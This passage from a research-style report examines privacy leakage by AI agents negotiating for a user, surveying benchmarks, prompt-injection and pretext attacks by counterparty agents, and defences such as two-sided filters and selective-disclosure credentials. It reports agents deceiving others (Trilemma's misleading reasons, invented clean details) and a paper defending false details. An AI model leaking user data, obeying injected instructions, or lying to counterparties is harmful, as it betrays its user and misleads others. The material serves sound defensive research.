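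Small error rates add up when two agents each translate a policy. If each agent had an independent 2 per cent chance of misreading each point in a 20-point policy, the chance that both would read the whole policy correctly would be $0.98^{40}$, or about 45 per cent. Agents built on similar models would probably make some of the same mistakes, so they would agree more often, but sometimes on a wrong reading. Kadaboina warns that even a single language model can interpret the same policy differently on two runs, and recommends a rule-based program or stored answers for real use.

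Shared terms help, but people can define them badly. In the text of IEEE's sample contracts, a tick means an activity is permitted and a circle means it is obligatory, but in the key under the table, a tick means "required" and a circle means "optional". Under SD-BASE, an agent that followed the text would conclude that the company must let customers take their data elsewhere, while an agent that followed the key would conclude that this is optional. The samples aren't binding, but two careful agents could sign the same contract and disagree about this duty.

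Even a shared DPV term for health data doesn't help if only one agent applies it to the appointments. The agents can probably agree on how to read a clause about named fields, companies and dates. To check, each could answer the same sample requests, such as whether the insurer may send the medication list to the underwriter in March, and they could compare their answers. Lee and Lee used this technique to compare versions of one policy, not the readings of two independent agents. The test wouldn't work for a phrase like "no longer than necessary" until the agents had replaced it with a date.

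## Testing agents against a counterparty that asks for too much

Careful terms do little to protect the traveller's data if the assistant discloses it during the negotiation. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving a language model the insurer's role, instructing it to ask for more data than the task needs, and recording what the assistant discloses.

### Three classes of data in ConVerse

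*CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) presents a test that closely resembles the Berlin purchase. An assistant plans a trip, a home purchase or an insurance package for one of 12 invented people. It can read that person's emails, calendar, medical history and financial records, and it negotiates with a service provider's agent. In each of 611 privacy tests, the provider's agent also tries to get one specific item of data and gives a plausible reason.

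The researchers sorted the data into three classes. The table's last column gives Claude Sonnet 4's results for arranging insurance.

| Class | Example | What the assistant should do | Tests in which it disclosed the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | The user's employer, when planning a holiday | Withhold it | 57.7% |
| Related but private | Dates of past trips, when planning the next one | Withhold it | 83.2% |
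| Related and useful | The user's possessions, when insuring them | Give a coarser fact, such as a range for their total value | 94.1% |

The assistant did worst on data it should have shared in a less detailed form. It also disclosed health data in 96.2 per cent of the insurance tests but 50 per cent of the property tests. Health is relevant to insurance, which seems to have made the assistant less careful about how much detail to send.

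Gomaa and colleagues report that privacy attacks succeeded 37 to 88 per cent of the time overall, but this range combines two sets of results. In the travel tests, which all seven models took, the success rate ranged from 27.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Flash to 88.5 per cent against GPT-5. Four of the models were tested in all three domains, and their rates ranged from 37.9 to 84.7 per cent.

The researchers also read seven of the conversations closely. The provider's agent typically made useful recommendations first, then asked for the data in the second or third turn, citing an outside requirement. The assistant never questioned whether the requirement existed. In one case it only needed to confirm that the user owned some sports equipment, but it also sent the dates, prices and shops. The assistant had no trusted source to check against in the test, but it could at least have asked for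 evidence.

In another 253 tests, the counterparty tried to make the assistant do something harmful, such as cancelling insurance the user needed. These attempts succeeded less often, in 10.7 per cent of cases with Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.4 per cent with GPT-5.

### Whether more capable models leak more

Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more. On the travel tests, Claude Haiku 3.5 completed 65.3 per cent of the required parts of a plan and leaked in 32.5 per cent of cases, while GPT-5 completed 96.6 per cent and leaked in 88.5 per cent. An assistant that shares more can often get a more suitable plan, but Claude Sonnet 4 completed 95.2 per cent and leaked in 55.8 per cent, so GPT-5's extra leaks did little to improve completion.

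A newer benchmark, *POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. Each assistant received a written policy stating what to withhold, and another model then pressed it for protected facts. Across 7,852 samples, the frontier models withheld more than 99 per cent of those facts, while the weakest small models disclosed over half. Among 20 models, privacy scores had a correlation of 0.75 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

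The written policy probably explains much of the difference, because capable models follow stated rules well. In ConVerse, the assistant had to work out for itself what the provider didn't need, and a model that prioritizes finishing the plan may share too much. The scoring differs too. Zheng and colleagues searched the conversation for the protected values, which could miss paraphrased disclosures, so the 99 per cent may be somewhat too high.

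Other recent results also count against a simple link between capability and leaks:

- In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the lowest leak rate, 14.5 per cent with a privacy prompt, while the open-weight base models leaked in more than half of the scenarios.
- In *MuPPET* (2026), which tests conversations among several people, Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked least and small open models leaked far more. Even so, the more useful models often had higher leak rates.
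- In *AgentCIScope*, Claude Opus 5 leaked less than Claude Sonnet 5 in the same framework.

None of these benchmarks included a rerun of the ConVerse tests, so they don't show how a current model would do on ConVerse. They do suggest that a builder can't predict an assistant's leak rate from its general ability, and that it's worth giving the assistant written instructions about what to withhold.

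### What it costs to reveal a limit

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested agents that negotiate refunds, bills, deposits and sales for a person. The benchmark has 252 situations, each with seven versions of the counterparty's behaviour, for 1,764 scenarios in total. Liu held some scenarios back for development and ran 1,435 on 17 open-weight models. The counterparty is a program with fixed bargaining rules, so every model faced the same opponent.

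An episode counts as a success if the agent gets the right outcome and breaches none of three duties from agency law:

- Loyalty: it never accepts a deal worse than the principal's limit.
- Obedience: it asks before going beyond its authority or sharing a protected document.
- Confidentiality: it doesn't reveal sensitive facts, bargaining weaknesses or the limit itself.

The models succeeded in 6 to 75 per cent of episodes. A simple rule-based program, written with some knowledge of how the scenarios were made, succeeded in 92 per cent, so the tasks were feasible. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48 per cent breached at least one duty, and a company that counted only completed deals would miss these breaches. The breach rate ranged from 18 per cent for the best model to 96 per cent for the worst.

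Liu also measured how much of the available gain an agent won for its principal:

$$\text{share of the gain} = \frac{v - r}{v^* - r}$$

Here $v$ is the value of the deal to the principal, $r$ is the value of a deal at the principal's limit, and $v^*$ is the best value a faithful agent could get. Suppose the Berlin insurer would accept as little as 140 euros and the traveller's limit is 180. A price of 152 euros saves 28 of the possible 40 euros, a share of 0.70.

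The rule-based program's share averaged 0.70, but it fell to zero when Liu added one sentence stating the principal's limit and changed nothing else in the program's strategy. The counterparty's rules guarantee this result, because once it detects the limit it offers exactly that amount and never improves the offer. Liu notes that today's language models often fail to exploit a limit they have learned, so the loss is a worst case. When Liu added such a sentence to the first message of two small language models, their share fell by about 0.3, counting only cases where they reached a deal with and without the sentence and hadn't already revealed the limit. The assistant should therefore not reveal its 180-euro budget, even though a budget may not seem sensitive.

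Pressure from the counterparty explained only part of the failures, since the models succeeded in only 38 per cent of episodes on average even when the counterparty cooperated. Success fell by 3 percentage points when the counterparty used a pretext to ask for an unneeded fact or asked directly about the limit, and by 12 points when it hid an instruction in its message, a technique called prompt injection.

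The largest model had 120 billion parameters, and Liu turned off extended reasoning or kept it low. The results therefore provide little evidence about the leading commercial assistants.

### Longer conversations and the choice of model

*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary conversations between two agents, such as negotiating with a landlord or writing to a psychiatrist, in which neither agent tries to extract information. The sender has a profile of its user with an average of about 147 facts, labeled in advance to show which suit each task. The benchmark has 4,410 combinations of sender, receiver and task. The researchers tested seven open-weight models as senders and five as receivers.

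The leak rate here is the share of unsuitable facts that the sender fully disclosed. Even a low rate can matter. If 100 facts are unsuitable for a task, a 5 per cent rate means the sender fully discloses five of them in one conversation.

Sharma and colleagues report that leaks rose up to threefold when conversations grew from one turn to six. The threefold rise occurred in one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, whose leak rate went from about 1.6 to 4.9 per cent. Qwen3-8B-Thinking stayed at about 2.4 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B went from roughly 0.6 to 0.8 per cent. One table in the paper shows these rates ten times too large, but the text and charts both give the smaller figures.

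In the six-turn conversations, most models leaked at the highest rate in the first turn or two. *PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when two agents worked together under privacy constraints. About three quarters of the worst privacy scores came within an agent's first three interactions. Ending conversations early would therefore prevent only some of the leaks, and the assistant's opening messages deserve the closest checks.

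The sender's model affected leakage much more than the receiver's. Average leak rates ranged from about 1 to 4 per cent across senders, but only from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent across receivers. Senders that completed more of the task generally leaked more. The reasoning versions of the Qwen models leaked slightly more than the ordinary ones, and the two smallest Qwen models leaked more than the largest.

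Prompts also affected how much the agents leaked. Asking them to respect contextual integrity cut leaks by about 60 per cent on average, with almost no loss in task performance, while stressing the task above all else raised leaks by 39 per cent. This is encouraging for the assistant's builder, who controls the sender and its prompt. But the receivers in this experiment were not told to press for data, and an insurer's agent might be.

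### Disclosure without a request

In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) ran 2,533 agents for 25 simulated days on an imitation of Reddit. Each agent carried a private profile of its user and could post in 124 communities. Of roughly 111,000 posts and replies, about 2 per cent leaked something from a profile. The rate was above 16 per cent in a community for introductions and below 2 per cent in some technical ones.

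The paper's headline leak rate of 45.3 per cent seems to come from a second experiment, since it can't describe that simulation. In the second experiment, single agents browsed and posted in a frozen copy of the platform. In four of the five versions, the researchers had added popular posts in which agents casually revealed details about their own users. Priyanshu and colleagues compare the 45.3 per cent with 19.95 per cent for OpenAI models on CIMemories, an earlier benchmark of single-turn tasks. But the two tests differ in several ways. An agent that can make 50 tool calls and write many posts has more chances to leak information, and a social site encourages posters to talk about themselves. Single-turn tests evidently miss a lot, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase comes from exposure to other agents.

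The reported rate stayed above 37.8 per cent even when the models were explicitly told to protect private information. This figure appears to be an average, because the models responded very differently. The instruction cut GPT-5's leaking posts from 2,296 to 482, but GPT-4o's only from 2,624 to 2,102.

The paper also gives two figures for how much more likely an agent is to disclose something after a peer has done so. It is 5.1 times in the introduction and about 8 times in the abstract and results. The paper's data support 8, and none of them produce 5.1. Replies leaked in 12.8 per cent of cases after a leaking reply and in 1.6 per cent after a clean one.

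Leaking replies cluster in communities such as introductions, where the next reply would be more likely to leak anyway, so even the eightfold difference may not be due to imitation. To separate imitation from the effect of the community, researchers would have to compare replies within the same community or add a leak to some threads at random.

### What the percentages count

The leak rates in these experiments have different denominators, so a builder can't rank the dangers by comparing them.

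| Experiment | What the counterparty does | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomaa and colleagues | Asks for one item it doesn't need | Attempts that obtained the item | 27.6–88.5% on travel |
| Zheng and colleagues | Presses for facts that a written policy protects | Protected facts disclosed | Under 1% for frontier models |
| Liu | Bargains, sometimes with pressure | Episodes in which the agent revealed the limit | 2–80% |
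| Sharma and colleagues | Converses normally | Unsuitable facts fully disclosed | About 1–5% |
| Priyanshu and colleagues | Posts on the same site | Apparently, posts that leaked something | 45.3% in the frozen copy |

### Whether any experiment gives the agents conflicting rules

In all of these experiments, the counterparty seeks or at least receives data that no privacy rule of its own requires it to have. Gomaa and colleagues acknowledge that norms vary between jurisdictions and leave this to later work.

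Park and colleagues come closer, because each of their two agents has its own privacy constraints. But they kept only scenarios in which the agents could reach the shared goal within those constraints. Even then, two GPT-5.1 agents finished the task without a privacy violation in only 56 per cent of the 100 scenarios. In a sample of failed tasks, 41 per cent failed because an agent made up details in place of the ones it couldn't disclose.

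*AgentCrypt* (2025) models its scenarios on American and European privacy laws, but the failures it reports are errors such as sending data to the wrong agent, rather than conflicts between laws. Kabgere simulates several legal regimes at once, but uses no language models, and the simulated laws never contradict each other.

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) studies conflicting goals within a single agent. Four employees let their agents divide up the work at a simulated company. Two of them, Alice and Carol, have privately refused to work with a colleague who harassed them, but one of them must. Another agent chairs the discussion and insists on hearing the real obstacle. An agent that tries to avoid the assignment can't simultaneously be honest, keep its employee's reason confidential and be sure the work gets settled.

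In tests of seven open-weight models, 71 per cent of the agents given no confidentiality instruction revealed whom their employee was avoiding. A general instruction reduced this to 29 per cent, and a strict, specific one to 1 per cent. But under the general instruction, only 16 of 70 runs ended with a valid division of the work. Of the 135 agents that tried to avoid the assignment, 107 gave false or misleading reasons. Of the two leading commercial models also tested, Claude Opus 5 rarely revealed the secret but often misled the others, while GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the secret more often but misled them less.

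In the Berlin purchase, an assistant with strict orders to protect the traveller's appointments might tell the insurer that there were none. It could instead say truthfully that the traveller declines to disclose them.

*Trilemma* gives both agents the same confidentiality instruction, so their privacy rules don't conflict. None of the experiments here tests such a conflict between language-model agents. They can show whether an agent keeps to its own side's rules under pressure and what it loses by doing so, but not whether it would recognise a contradiction, tell a legal duty from a company's preference, or choose a safe default. An agent could get a perfect leak rate by refusing every request, without understanding any of this.

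A builder could test these abilities by keeping the Berlin purchase the same and changing only the rule that the insurer's agent reports.

| Rule on the insurer's side | Good response from the assistant |
|---|---|
| Company policy asks for two years of appointments | Withhold them and offer the current conditions, if the traveller agrees |
| A real law requires evidence of health but doesn't specify the form | Offer a doctor's letter |
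| The insurer's agent cites a law that doesn't exist | Ask for the text, and don't treat the claim as established |
| A real law requires the insurer to keep data that it must delete under the GDPR | Send nothing more, and report the conflict |

The same conversation could then have four different right answers, and an agent that always refused or always complied would fail most of them.

### How to build a test

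A builder can combine the best parts of the published designs, using invented people throughout.

1. Plant traceable facts. Liu gives each sensitive fact a distinctive value, such as an unusual account balance, and searches the agent's messages for it. The search ignores values that the counterparty wrote first and documents that the principal agreed to share. Because a search misses paraphrases, a person or a second model should also read a sample of the conversations.
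2. Decide the right answer for every fact before the test begins. The agent should send some facts, withhold others and give a coarser version of the rest. ConVerse stores an acceptable coarser version beside many of its private details. Some scenarios should also end without a deal, as about 10 per cent of Liu's do.
3. Vary the pressure but keep the facts the same. Each situation needs a cooperative version for comparison. Other versions can use a broad request, a claim of authority, a hidden instruction, a series of narrow questions or a gradual approach over several turns. Zheng and colleagues found that narrow yes-or-no questions and gradual approaches did the most damage to privacy, so a test with only blunt requests would make an agent look safer than it is.
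4. Score omissions and false statements as well as leaks. An agent that withholds the medication list from a travel insurer has failed, and so has one that invents a clean medical history.
5. Repeat every scenario. An agent can handle a task safely once and leak on a later attempt, as the repeated runs in *AgentCIScope* showed.

How the scores are combined also matters. Zheng and colleagues average the share of protected facts withheld with the share of useful facts sent, so an agent that refuses everything scores 50 per cent, as does one that reveals everything. *PrivacyAlign* counts a response as clean only if it neither leaks nor omits anything the task needs, so both agents would score zero. With a privacy prompt, GPT-5.5 gave clean responses in 70.7 per cent of cases. It leaked in 14.5 per cent, which means that in roughly another 15 per cent it omitted something necessary without leaking.

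### How many episodes are enough

Suppose the assistant goes through 300 episodes without a leak. Its true leak rate could still be above zero. If the rate is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

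An agent that leaks nothing in 300 test episodes could still have a true leak rate of about 1 per cent, or 10,000 leaks in a million exchanges. With no leaks in $n$ episodes, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is roughly $3/n$, so the builder would need about 3,000 episodes without a leak to bring it down to 0.1 per cent. A single leak in 300 episodes raises the limit from 1 to about 1.6 per cent.

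The calculation fails if the episodes resemble each other too closely. Seven versions of one situation share the same facts, so an agent that handles one correctly will often handle the others correctly too. If each situation has $m$ versions and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, the number of independent episodes is effectively

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With seven versions of each situation and a correlation of 0.5, 300 episodes count as only 75 independent ones, and the upper limit on the leak rate rises to about 4 per cent. If the versions always gave the same result, the 300 episodes would count as 43, and the limit would be almost 7 per cent. To account for this, Liu resamples whole situations when calculating the uncertainty. In a test with no leaks, resampling would always return zero, so the builder needs more distinct situations.

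If the detector finds only half of the leaks, 300 apparently clean episodes are compatible with a true leak rate of about 2 per cent. The limit also applies only to counterparties like the ones in the test. An insurer whose agent learns from thousands of conversations which approach works could make the same assistant leak much more often.

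## Limiting what leaves the sender

If the traveller's appointments stay on the traveller's phone, nobody has to settle how long the insurer may keep them, whether they may be sent to India or whether the American underwriter may read them. Most rules on these matters bind only whoever holds the data. Sending less also protects the traveller from an insurer that breaks its promises, which careful terms can't do. Sending less doesn't help where a law requires the assistant's side to disclose something, or where the insurer can't price the policy without it.

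### Withholding, coarsening and answering yes or no

The assistant can withhold anything the task doesn't need, such as the partner's details. If the insurer does need something, the assistant can try abstraction, which replaces a detail with a coarser fact that still serves the task. For example, if an insurer charges everyone aged 30 to 39 the same price, the assistant can send the age band instead of the birthday.

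A yes-or-no answer can reveal even less. The insurer may want two years of appointments just to learn whether the traveller has been in hospital, which the assistant can answer with a yes or no. But a series of such answers can reveal much more. Each one can halve the remaining possibilities, so $n$ answers can identify one value among $2^n$. Sixteen well-chosen questions are enough to find an exact date of birth, because a hundred years contain about 36,500 dates and $2^{16}$ is 65,536. The assistant therefore has to keep track of everything a counterparty has learned, not judge each question on its own.

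### Proving one fact with a signed credential

The insurer may not believe a coarse answer. A passport scan is evidence of a birth date, but "aged 30 to 39" is only the assistant's word. A selective disclosure credential can prove one fact without revealing the rest of the document. In a format called SD-JWT (Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens), an issuer such as a government office signs a set of facts, and the holder later chooses which ones to show. Nandakumar and Jennings (2026), in *SD Agent*, describe how it works:

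1. For each fact, the issuer generates a long random string, called a salt, and combines it with the fact's name and value.
2. The issuer computes a hash of each combination and signs the list of hashes, together with a public key that belongs to the holder.
3. The holder sends the signed list, plus the salts and values of only the facts it wants to reveal.
4. The recipient recomputes the hash of each revealed fact and checks that it is on the signed list.
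5. The holder also signs a message with its private key, which proves that it didn't copy someone else's credential.

Without salts, the insurer could hash all 36,500 birth dates and see which hash was on the list. Each fact also needs its own salt. The worked examples in *SD Agent* use the same salt for three different fields. Developers shouldn't copy this, because a recipient who sees one field and its salt could then test guesses about the other two.

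Nandakumar and Jennings apply the format to Agent Cards, so an agent can show different skills to different clients. Their draft expired on 1 September 2026, but the format also works for facts about people.

The insurer has to trust the issuer, and the issuer must have signed the right fact in advance. A credential that contains only a date of birth can't prove an age band. For the medical questions, the traveller would need a doctor willing to sign a statement such as "no hospital stay in the past two years". If the traveller shows the same credential to two insurers, the insurers can match the signatures and work out that they share a customer, unless the issuer supplied separate copies. The credential also doesn't limit what the insurer does with a fact after seeing it.

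### Computing where the data lies

The assistant could also keep the medication list on the traveller's phone and run the insurer's pricing formula there, so that only the premium leaves the phone. But the insurer would have to reveal its formula and trust the phone to run it unaltered. If the formula runs on the insurer's server instead, the traveller has to trust the insurer with the list.

Secure hardware offers a way around this. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The processor signs a statement identifying the program, and each side checks that statement before sending anything. The assistant then sends the list, the insurer's agent sends the formula, and the program returns a premium and erases the list and the formula.

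The agents could also use such a program to agree on a price, but the result can reveal their limits even though the hardware keeps the inputs secret. Suppose again that the traveller would pay up to 180 euros and the insurer would accept as little as 140. A program that splits the difference would set the price at 160. The assistant has the traveller's limit, so it could calculate the insurer's as $2 \times 160 - 180 = 140$, and the insurer's agent could calculate the traveller's in the same way. The agents would reveal less if the insurer named a price in advance and the program reported only whether it was within the traveller's budget.

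Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone has to check that the program doesn't leak data. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware, sometimes by tampering with the machine, so it would be safer if neither the insurer nor the traveller owned it. Even then, the insurer will probably ask for medical records if the traveller makes a claim.

### The two-filter design

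These techniques don't help if the assistant gives away the original detail in conversation. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) addresses this with a filter on each side of the assistant.

The outgoing filter stands between the assistant and the user's records:

1. The assistant asks for something from the records, such as the home address.
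2. The result goes first to a separate language model. This model sees the data and a set of rules for that kind of task, but not the assistant's request or anything the counterparty wrote.
3. The model passes on, coarsens or removes each item. An address becomes "London region", for example, and an exact age becomes "adult".
4. The assistant receives only the filtered version, so no counterparty can talk it into revealing the original.

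The incoming filter handles the counterparty's messages:

1. A language model converts each message into fields from a fixed list, such as a price or a type of cover.
2. An ordinary program checks every field against its permitted values or data type and deletes anything that isn't on the list.
3. The program replaces names and other free text with labels such as "hotel_1", and restores the names when the assistant replies.

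The list has no field for urgency, flattery or an order to ignore earlier instructions, so none of these reaches the assistant. In one test, a counterparty asked for prescription details as part of a "medical compatibility check", and the filter removed the request because it matched no field.

A language model wrote both sets of rules from recorded conversations. It drew the fields from ordinary conversations only, because attacks would have added fields that an honest seller doesn't need. It based the coarsening rules on both ordinary conversations and attacks, to account for what a task requires and what an attacker wants.

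When the two sides' rules conflict, the incoming filter can delete legal information the assistant needs. If the insurer's agent wrote that Indian law required some health record, the filter would delete the claim unless its list had fields for the law's name, section and effect. This would protect the assistant from an invented law, but also keep it from learning about a real one. A builder would have to add those fields, and the assistant would still have to check the claim.

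### Results on ConVerse

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the filters on ConVerse, in which a service provider's agent asks for unneeded data or tries to make the assistant do something harmful. Across travel, property and insurance, GPT-5 failed 84.7 per cent of the privacy tests without the filters and 10.2 per cent with them. Its failure rate in the security tests fell from 60.4 to 3.4 per cent.

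The table shows what each filter contributed in the travel tests with GPT-5. The last column gives the share of the plan's required parts that the assistant completed during the privacy tests.

| Filters in use | Privacy failures | Security failures | Plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Outgoing only | 29.3% | 30.8% | 98.8% |
| Incoming only | 20.7% | 1.1% | 95.6% |
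| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% | 95.6% |

The incoming filter reduced privacy failures even though it doesn't touch the user's data, so the way the counterparty asks must account for much of the leakage. The filters did little harm to the plans. GPT-5's average plan rating rose from 8.07 to 8.42, perhaps because the assistant had less irrelevant material to read. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed slightly fewer of the required parts, 86.7 per cent instead of 90.5.

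Abdelnabi and colleagues also tried a simpler filter that passes or blocks each item whole. It let through 67.3 per cent of privacy attacks, against 5.5 per cent for their own design on the same tests, but their design also had an incoming filter. A fairer comparison is with their outgoing filter alone, which coarsens data. That still did much better than the simpler filter, letting through 29.3 per cent on the full set of travel tests, which has about twice as many tests.

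In most of the remaining privacy failures, the assistant gave the right kind of answer but with too much detail, such as "rock climbing and scuba diving" instead of "high-risk adventure activities". About three quarters of the remaining security failures were attempts to change what the user wanted, mostly by selling unneeded extras in the insurance tests. Insurers normally offer extras, so these offers pass the incoming filter. False prices pass too, and the filter removes the pushy language that might have made the assistant suspicious. The outgoing filter makes each field less specific on its own, so a region, a family structure and a rare allergy could still identify someone when combined.

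The design works only for kinds of tasks that already have rules prepared. Buying insurance needs a limited vocabulary, but an open-ended collaboration would need so much free text that the labels would hide most of the content. The tests used models from 2025 and the benchmark's standard attacks, but a real counterparty could study the list of fields and adapt its attacks.

### Whether a coarse answer holds up

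People often ask again when they get a vague answer. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how little information will satisfy the recipient. Seven models wrote replies in 792 everyday scenarios, such as asking a manager for time off, and then answered two follow-up questions. Another model read the conversation and tried to guess the private facts.

The models withheld the facts, made them vaguer or replaced them with plausible false ones. The follow-up questions weakened vague answers most, raising the share of facts guessed exactly by 11.8 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for withholding and 3.9 for false details. A vague answer narrows the possibilities and shows that the sender is hiding something, and the models tended to reveal more of the truth when pressed.

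Xiao and colleagues combine privacy and usefulness in one score:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{leakage}) \times \text{usefulness}$$

False details scored highest, at 0.764, followed by withholding at 0.730, no protection at 0.694 and coarsening at 0.664. False details came first because the replies were more useful, but withholding leaked the least for all seven models, even after the follow-up questions.

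An assistant that gave an insurer false medical details could leave the traveller without valid cover. Xiao and colleagues exclude cases where the recipient has a legitimate need for the exact value, and defend false details only when they concern the user. One of their own examples goes beyond that limit, because the agent protects a colleague who had been disciplined by telling the user's partner that an invented man was responsible.

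The poor result for coarsening is weaker evidence against the outgoing filter, because the models in these tests knew the true value and could fall back on it under pressure. An assistant behind the filter has only the coarse version, so it can't do this.

### Defences that judge each disclosure

Two other methods from 2026 use a model to assess each disclosure as it comes up, so they are better suited to unfamiliar tasks. In *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added an instructor, a small model that reads each new message or file and outputs instructions on what the agent may share. They trained it on conversations in which its earlier instructions had failed to prevent a leak.

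In 100 new scenarios, the agent with the trained instructor withheld 94.2 per cent of the private items and sent 80.6 per cent of the items it should share. Without any defence, it withheld only 36.8 per cent and sent 80.7 per cent. With a guard model that had similar training but could only allow or block messages, it withheld 83.6 per cent but sent only 69.0 per cent, because it had no guidance on fixing blocked messages and sometimes gave up. When the researchers searched for new attacks against the trained instructor, the share of private items withheld fell to 79.5 per cent.

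*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) has the agent plan the whole task before it sends anything. The planner records where each piece of data came from and who would receive it, and another agent works out what each recipient could infer by combining that data with what they already know. If the plan reveals too much, the planner first tries to omit the data, then to make it less precise, then to mask it, and asks the user only as a last resort.

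The tests covered 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences with six models. The share of tasks with a leak fell by 53 to 80 per cent, and the share of sequences without any leak rose by 22 to 55 percentage points. For three of the models, simply telling the agent to protect privacy changed the share of leak-free tasks by at most 3.2 percentage points, and lowered it for one.

With PrivacyFlow, Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked in 5 per cent of tasks. A sequence has about six tasks, so about a quarter of sequences contained a leak. The method also took 3.9 times as long with Gemini. Gemini's average task score fell only from 0.970 to 0.942, but DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 0.902 to 0.716. No program enforces the approved plan, so the agent carrying it out can still send something else.

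A cheaper method checks only the finished message. In *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests*, Cai, Huang and Hou (2026) had a small local model rewrite each email according to a list of what to keep, make less specific and leave out. A separate model then checked the result. With this method, 6 of 149 emails leaked information, compared with 17 under an ordinary checker that returned bad drafts to the agent. When the request pressed for exact values or raw records, the figures were 28 and 42.

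These percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For the Berlin purchase, the outgoing filter is probably the best starting point, because insurance is a familiar kind of task and the assistant can't reveal data it doesn't have. PrivacyFlow's check on what the recipient could infer would help with the filter's main gap, which is that the recipient can combine several coarse facts.

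### When coarsened data stops being personal data

If a coarsened file no longer counts as personal data, the GDPR's limits on retention and transfer don't apply to it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a related question in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with codes or similar substitutes in place of names. Some of the people affected complained that the agency hadn't told them about Deloitte.

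The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release on the ruling, sets out three findings:

- A personal opinion always relates to the person who expresses it.
- Pseudonymised data isn't personal data for everyone in every case. It may not be for a recipient who is effectively unable to identify the people concerned.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the collector knows when it collects the data. The agency had this duty whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

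The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal data the same way as the GDPR. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which follow the ruling and confirm that the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and not for another. According to Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026), data is anonymous only if the likelihood of identifying someone is insignificant, for example because it would take disproportionate effort or a law forbids it. A contractual ban carries less weight than a legal one, so the underwriter's promise not to look anyone up wouldn't be enough on its own to make the data anonymous. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*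 (2026).

The Commission had meanwhile put its own reading of the ruling into the Digital Omnibus, its proposal to amend the GDPR. Stalla-Bourdillon (2026), in *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*, reports that the EU's data protection authorities gave a negative opinion and that the Council, which represents the member states, rejected the Commission's approach in February 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council agreed in October to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament. In *Ranking* (2026), the campaign group noyb counted more than 1,000 privacy amendments in the Parliament.

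Coarsening alone therefore changes little for the traveller. "Aged 30 to 39, lives in Germany, takes medicine for high blood pressure" describes many people, and may be anonymous for an insurer that knows nothing else about the customer. But once the insurer sells a policy in the traveller's name, the same facts relate to an identified person and are personal data, however coarse.

If the underwriter gets a coded file and has no realistic way to find the traveller's name, the file may not be personal data for the underwriter. It remains personal data for the insurer, and if the GDPR covers the insurer, the court's reasoning suggests that the insurer must still tell the traveller about the underwriter.

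### The insurer's list, rewritten

An insurer needs less information to quote a price than to issue a policy, so the assistant can get the quote first and give the traveller's name only if the traveller accepts it. The table gives the least revealing answers that should still allow a quote, assuming the traveller agrees to share the health information.

| Request | Answer for a quote | Can the assistant reduce it? |
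|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | Age band on the day of departure | Yes, though the policy may need the exact date |
| Home address | Germany | Yes |
| Passport number | Nothing | **No.** Part of a number is useless, so the assistant sends all of it or none, and a quote doesn't need it |
| Medication list | The conditions being treated, and whether the treatment has changed recently | Partly. **Not if the price depends on the exact drug or dose** |
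| Two years of appointments | Yes or no to whether the traveller has had a hospital stay or a new diagnosis in that time | Yes |
| The partner's details | Nothing, because the partner isn't travelling | Yes |

The insurer also needs the destination and length of the trip. Once the traveller buys the policy, the assistant has to share the exact dates, because they determine when the cover starts and ends.

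With these answers, the agents no longer have to agree on terms for the appointments or the partner's details. They still have to agree on how long to keep the medical answers and whether the underwriter may see them.

The assistant also has to make sure a coarse answer isn't misleading. If the traveller has had a heart attack, the answer "takes medicine for high blood pressure" could be true and still give the insurer grounds to refuse a claim. A serious condition that affects the price is therefore one of the items the assistant can't reduce.

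## Passing the task to a third agent

Suppose the traveller agrees to the reduced answers. The insurer's agent has an age band, a country, the trip details and a list of medical conditions, and it forwards them to the American underwriter's agent to get a price. The traveller's assistant takes no part in that exchange. The traveller's protection now depends on what is sent with the file, the companies' contracts and the software between the agents.

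### What should travel with the file

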